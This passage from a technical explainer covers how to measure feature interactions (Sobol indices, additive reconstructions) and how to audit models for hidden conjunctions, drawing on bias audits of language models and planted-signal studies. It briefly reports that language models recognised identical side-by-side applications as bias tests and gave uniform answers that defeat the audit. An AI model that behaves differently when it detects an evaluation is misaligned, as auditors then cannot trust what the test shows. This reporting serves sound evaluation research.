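The paper gives two results for ResNet-101. Among the ResNets, whose names include their number of layers, the mean dimension rose with depth up to about 50 layers and then levelled off. It also rose during training.

These figures aren't comparable with those for the digit classifier, because both the features and the output are different. Because pixels are correlated, the researchers used principal components as features. These are weighted combinations of pixels that have no linear correlation with one another. The output was the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it includes softmax. The components can still depend on one another nonlinearly, which probably explains why some of the averages for individual layers of LeNet-5 were below 1, which is impossible for independent features.

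A mean dimension well above 1 doesn't show that a network has learned interactions from its data, either. The same researchers tested a small, untrained network with random weights and 200 random inputs. Its mean dimension was 1.86 with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and 1.05 with the smoother tanh function.

### Reconstructing a model from low-order terms

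Researchers can also measure the importance of high-order interactions by checking how well a model's low-order terms reproduce its output. Ferrere and colleagues did this on six tabular datasets with 8 to 81 features, using their method for continuous features. Main effects, either alone or with pairwise terms, explained between 85% and 100% of the variance in the models' predictions. For census income and the critical temperature of superconductors, main effects alone explained 86% to 94%.

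Some of the unexplained variance is estimation error. A neural additive model of California house prices has no interactions by design, yet its estimated main effects explained only 94% of its variance, so the other 6% can't come from interactions. For boosted trees on the same data, main effects and pairwise interactions left 14% unexplained, and it isn't clear how much of that comes from interactions among three or more features.

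Main effects did much worse on some of the datasets that Ferrere and colleagues used to test their method for categorical features:

| Task | Model | Variance explained by main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Classifier | about 100% |
| Handwritten digits, probability of a 3 | Neural network | 54% |
| Connect-4 positions | Random forest | 45% |
| Dota 2 matches | Deep neural network | 36% |
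| Poker hands | Transformer | 0.3% |

The poker result makes sense because the features are the rank and suit of each of five cards, and the value of a hand depends on how the cards match. One card alone is almost no help. A flush requires all five suits to match, which happens in about one hand in 500. This is a rare conjunction of five features, but the model should use it. An auditor therefore can't treat a high-order interaction as a sign of a spurious rule.

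For the digits, adding interactions between nearby pixels raised the explained variance from 54% to 86%, but this took 10,000 functions. The output was a probability, so softmax may account for some of these interactions too.

### What a small remainder can hide

A model can contain a harmful conjunction even when low-order terms explain almost all of its variance. In the earlier example with rare marks, the X-ray score $c+x_1x_2x_3$ has a mean dimension of 1.007, and main effects and pairs explain 99.7% of its variance, so it looks almost perfectly additive by either measure. But when all three marks are present, the rule raises the score by one point, and its main effects and pairs reproduce only about 0.27 points of that increase.

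The whole rule accounts for only about 0.4% of the variance, so the 14% that Ferrere and colleagues left unexplained for the boosted trees could include about 35 rules of that size.

The hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found among important sets would do little to help find such a rule, because its smaller subsets have very little variance when the marks are rare.

### Additive effects that look like interactions

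Researchers have looked for combined cues most directly in audits of how models treat people. When a model scores résumés, for example, race and gender should not affect the score, so names that signal them are proxy features. An *intersectional* audit tests whether a model treats people with a combination of identities differently than the separate effects of those identities would suggest.

A common test flags a combination of identities if it lies farther from a reference group than either identity does alone. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show that this test does not distinguish interaction from addition. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than the reference for anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher for depression. If the two effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on one scale and 4 on the other. Her distance from the reference is then 5,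 so the test flags the combination even though the effects do not interact.

Rahul and colleagues instead fit a regression in which every identity has its own effect and no two interact. They then measure how far a group's average answers are from the regression's prediction. If a dataset has only two attributes and they are balanced, this distance for identities $a$ and $b$ is

$$\big\|\bar y_{ab}-\bar y_a-\bar y_b+\bar y\big\| ,$$

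where $\bar y_{ab}$ is the average for people with both identities and $\bar y$ is the overall average. The expression inside the bars is the functional ANOVA term for the pair. Squaring the distance and averaging over all combinations of the two attributes would therefore give the variance behind the pair's Sobol index, summed over the questions. Rahul and colleagues report the individual distances, which show which combinations interact.

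To see how large a distance can be by chance, the researchers keep each person's predicted answers and randomly flip the signs of the prediction errors. This preserves the effect of each identity but removes the interactions. The common test usually shuffles the identities instead, which removes both the individual effects and the interactions.

They compared the two tests on 150 artificial datasets without interactions. The common test flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations in each dataset, and theirs flagged 0.09. When they planted interactions, their test found 84% of them. The common test found only 32%, even with the better method of judging chance, because it tends to miss interactions that affect different traits than the separate identities do.

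Neither test is reliable for every kind of answer. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the artificial answers to a four-point or five-point scale, their method flagged at least one combination in 20% of the datasets without planted interactions. Rounding creates real interactions in the rounded answers, much as a threshold does in a classifier's decisions.

For the main audit, 14 language models answered 82 questions about each of 10,000 invented people in India. The descriptions varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. In the 13 open models, the new test flagged an average of 22 combinations, or 3.0%, and the common test flagged 52, with only about nine flagged by both.

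The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest of any pair in every model. For example, all 13 open models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. But the effects were small. A typical model's anxiety score for this group was 0.28 points below the additive prediction, on a scale from 0 to 21. Only about half of all flagged combinations appeared again in a fresh sample, and some effects changed direction when the prompt was reworded.

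The main test found little evidence of interactions with caste, but many groups were too small to test. Rahul and colleagues therefore wrote four versions of the same description, varying only caste (Brahmin or Dalit) and class (rich or poor working class). In 12 of the 13 open models, the interaction between caste and class was larger than that of a comparison pair they didn't expect to interact. The Liu–Owen estimator squares this same interaction contrast for a pair of features. The second test worked because the researchers created the combinations instead of waiting for enough of them to occur in a sample.

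### Résumé scores

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited 13 model variants on eight platforms. Each variant rated three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100, both without a name and with names that signalled a Black, Hispanic or White man or woman. The main analysis compared each of these six groups with the nameless version and found many differences. However, this comparison can't distinguish an interaction between race and gender from separate effects of each that add together. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an underqualified applicant's résumé lower scores under all six groups' names than with no name.

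Webster also tested directly for an interaction between race and gender, and found one in both Gemini variants on a résumé for a human resources job (p = 0.023 for Flash and 0.029 for Pro). These results are tentative because Webster didn't correct for the number of tests. With 13 variants and three résumés, there are 39 possible tests, and about two would give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The average differences from the nameless résumé show what the two interactions look like:

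| Name | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| Black man | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Hispanic woman | −4.8 | +0.7 |
| Hispanic man | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| White woman | −5.4 | +1.8 |
| White man | −14.9 | −1.6 |

If the six groups are equally common, one can compute Sobol indices from these averages. For Flash, race accounts for 46% of the variance between groups, gender for 10%, and their interaction for 43%. For Pro, the figures are 19%, 45% and 36%. The two interaction indices are similar, but Flash gave its lowest scores to White men and Pro gave its lowest to Black men. An auditor would need the averages as well as the indices to notice this. Random variation in the averages can inflate the interaction indices.

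An absence of interactions isn't always a good sign, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same score will look free of bias in any test based on differences between scores. Grok 3 gave the same average score to all six groups on two of the three résumés. When Webster submitted all three résumés for the human resources job, Grok gave 92 to the suitable applicant, 92 to an applicant with call centre experience and 89 to a finance manager.

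### Interactions in legal judgments

The audits above tested only pairs. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) also studied larger sets of phrases, in four language models, two of them trained for law. To decide which phrases a model should use, sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled the phrases in criminal cases as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden for judging a particular defendant.

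In one case, Andy chased and bit someone while carrying an axe, and Bob hit someone with a shovel and caused a death. For a judgment about Andy, "chased" and "with an axe" are relevant, "morning" is irrelevant, and "with a shovel" is forbidden because it describes Bob. The experts chose ten phrases in this case, which gives 1,024 ways to mask them.

The method expresses the log-odds of the model's judgment as a sum of AND and OR effects. An AND effect applies when all the phrases in a set are present, and an OR effect applies when any of them is. The method first divides the log-odds between the two kinds of effect to minimise their total strength, then computes the AND effects as Möbius coefficients. An AND effect counts as reliable if its set has at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The method divides each OR effect equally among its phrases and counts the relevant phrases'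 share as reliable.

The researchers concluded that over half of the interactions reflected clearly unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment. This is strong evidence that a correct judgment can depend on the wrong phrases, but the proportion depends on the scoring rules. Under these rules, a set that combines "chased" with "morning" is reliable, although the time of day is irrelevant, while one that combines "chased" with Bob's shovel is unreliable, even if the model uses the shovel to tell the two men apart.

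The score for a case also adds up the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs. If a judgment has one reliable effect of 1 and two unreliable effects of 3 and −3, the reliable share is only one seventh, even though the unreliable effects cancel on the full text. The researchers found many effects that partly cancel. Such effects could still matter if someone reworded the case so that only one of them applied.

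### How the design of an audit affects its result

Audits of similar tasks can reach different conclusions, possibly in part because auditors present the inputs differently. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this with 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated one application at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. Names signalled the applicants' race and gender.

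None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the difference between Black and White job applicants reversed when the models ranked applicants instead of rating them. They estimated this interaction between race and question format at 0.01, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so this test alone can't rule out a reversal.

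An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as race. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the same group first could easily mistake the effect of position for bias.

A similar error occurred in the study because names were correlated with applications. In a small test of reworded prompts, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the names in that test were attached to different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

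Making everything except the name identical caused another problem when the models ranked applicants side by side. The models gave all four applicants the same rank every time, whether the applications differed in a hobby or in a name that signalled race. When later asked an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties therefore can't show how a model would rank applicants with different qualifications. For this reason, someone testing a language model for a conjunction should avoid showing it every combination of proxies side by side.

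None of these four audits used Sobol indices. They also differed in the highest order of interaction they tested:

| Audit | Measure | Highest order |
|---|---|---|
| Rahul and colleagues | Distance from an additive prediction | 2 |
| Webster | Two-way analysis of variance | 2 |
| *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* | AND and OR effects | All the chosen phrases, 10 in the example |
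| Vohra and Ravikiran | Regression, race by question format | 2 |

### Explanations and planted signals

These methods are hard to evaluate on real models because nobody knows in advance which interactions a model contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a spurious signal. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then tested whether explanations of the trained network revealed the planted signal.

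To check whether a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to the planted class, they treated it as relying on the signal. They treated a network as normal if fewer than 10% of the images changed to the planted class for every signal and class.

There were three types of explanation. Heat maps showed which pixels affected the output. Concept scores measured how much a prediction depended on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The third type listed the training images that most influenced a prediction.

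Heat maps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose an image that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the heat maps matched the tag's location with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the heat maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could wrongly conclude that a normal network relied on it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

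Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps of the flawed and normal networks on images without the tag. On the hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers consider weak, so these heat maps did differ between the networks. But an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and the difference alone doesn't identify the tag as the cause.

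The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who had not been warned about spurious signals gave the flawed network a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations led these participants to reject the network. Among those who had been warned, only the group with concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

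The researchers confirmed the problem by adding the signal and recording whether the prediction changed. This check was more reliable than the explanations they tested. An auditor can do the same for any suspected proxy but, as with Sobol indices, has to think of the proxy first.

### Testing a planted conjunction

Adebayo and colleagues planted their signals one at a time, so even a perfect result would not show that a method can find a conjunction. The planted rules in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* came closer to testing this, but they involved only two words. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on interactions of five features, but in a synthetic function rather than a trained network. Rahul and colleagues planted pairs and added them to the answers instead of training a model to use them.

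A direct test would train a network on images covering all eight combinations of three marks, with the label changed only when all three are present. The training labels alone can't guarantee that the network learns this conjunction, so the researchers would then check by running it on all eight versions of new images.

They could then estimate the Sobol indices without telling the auditor which marks mattered. The test should cover both common and rare marks, because the same rule can look almost additive or almost purely three-way depending on how common the marks are. It should also include a second network that gives each mark a separate effect. This network should have little or no interaction between the marks on the logit, so the auditor would have to distinguish it from the network that learned the conjunction.
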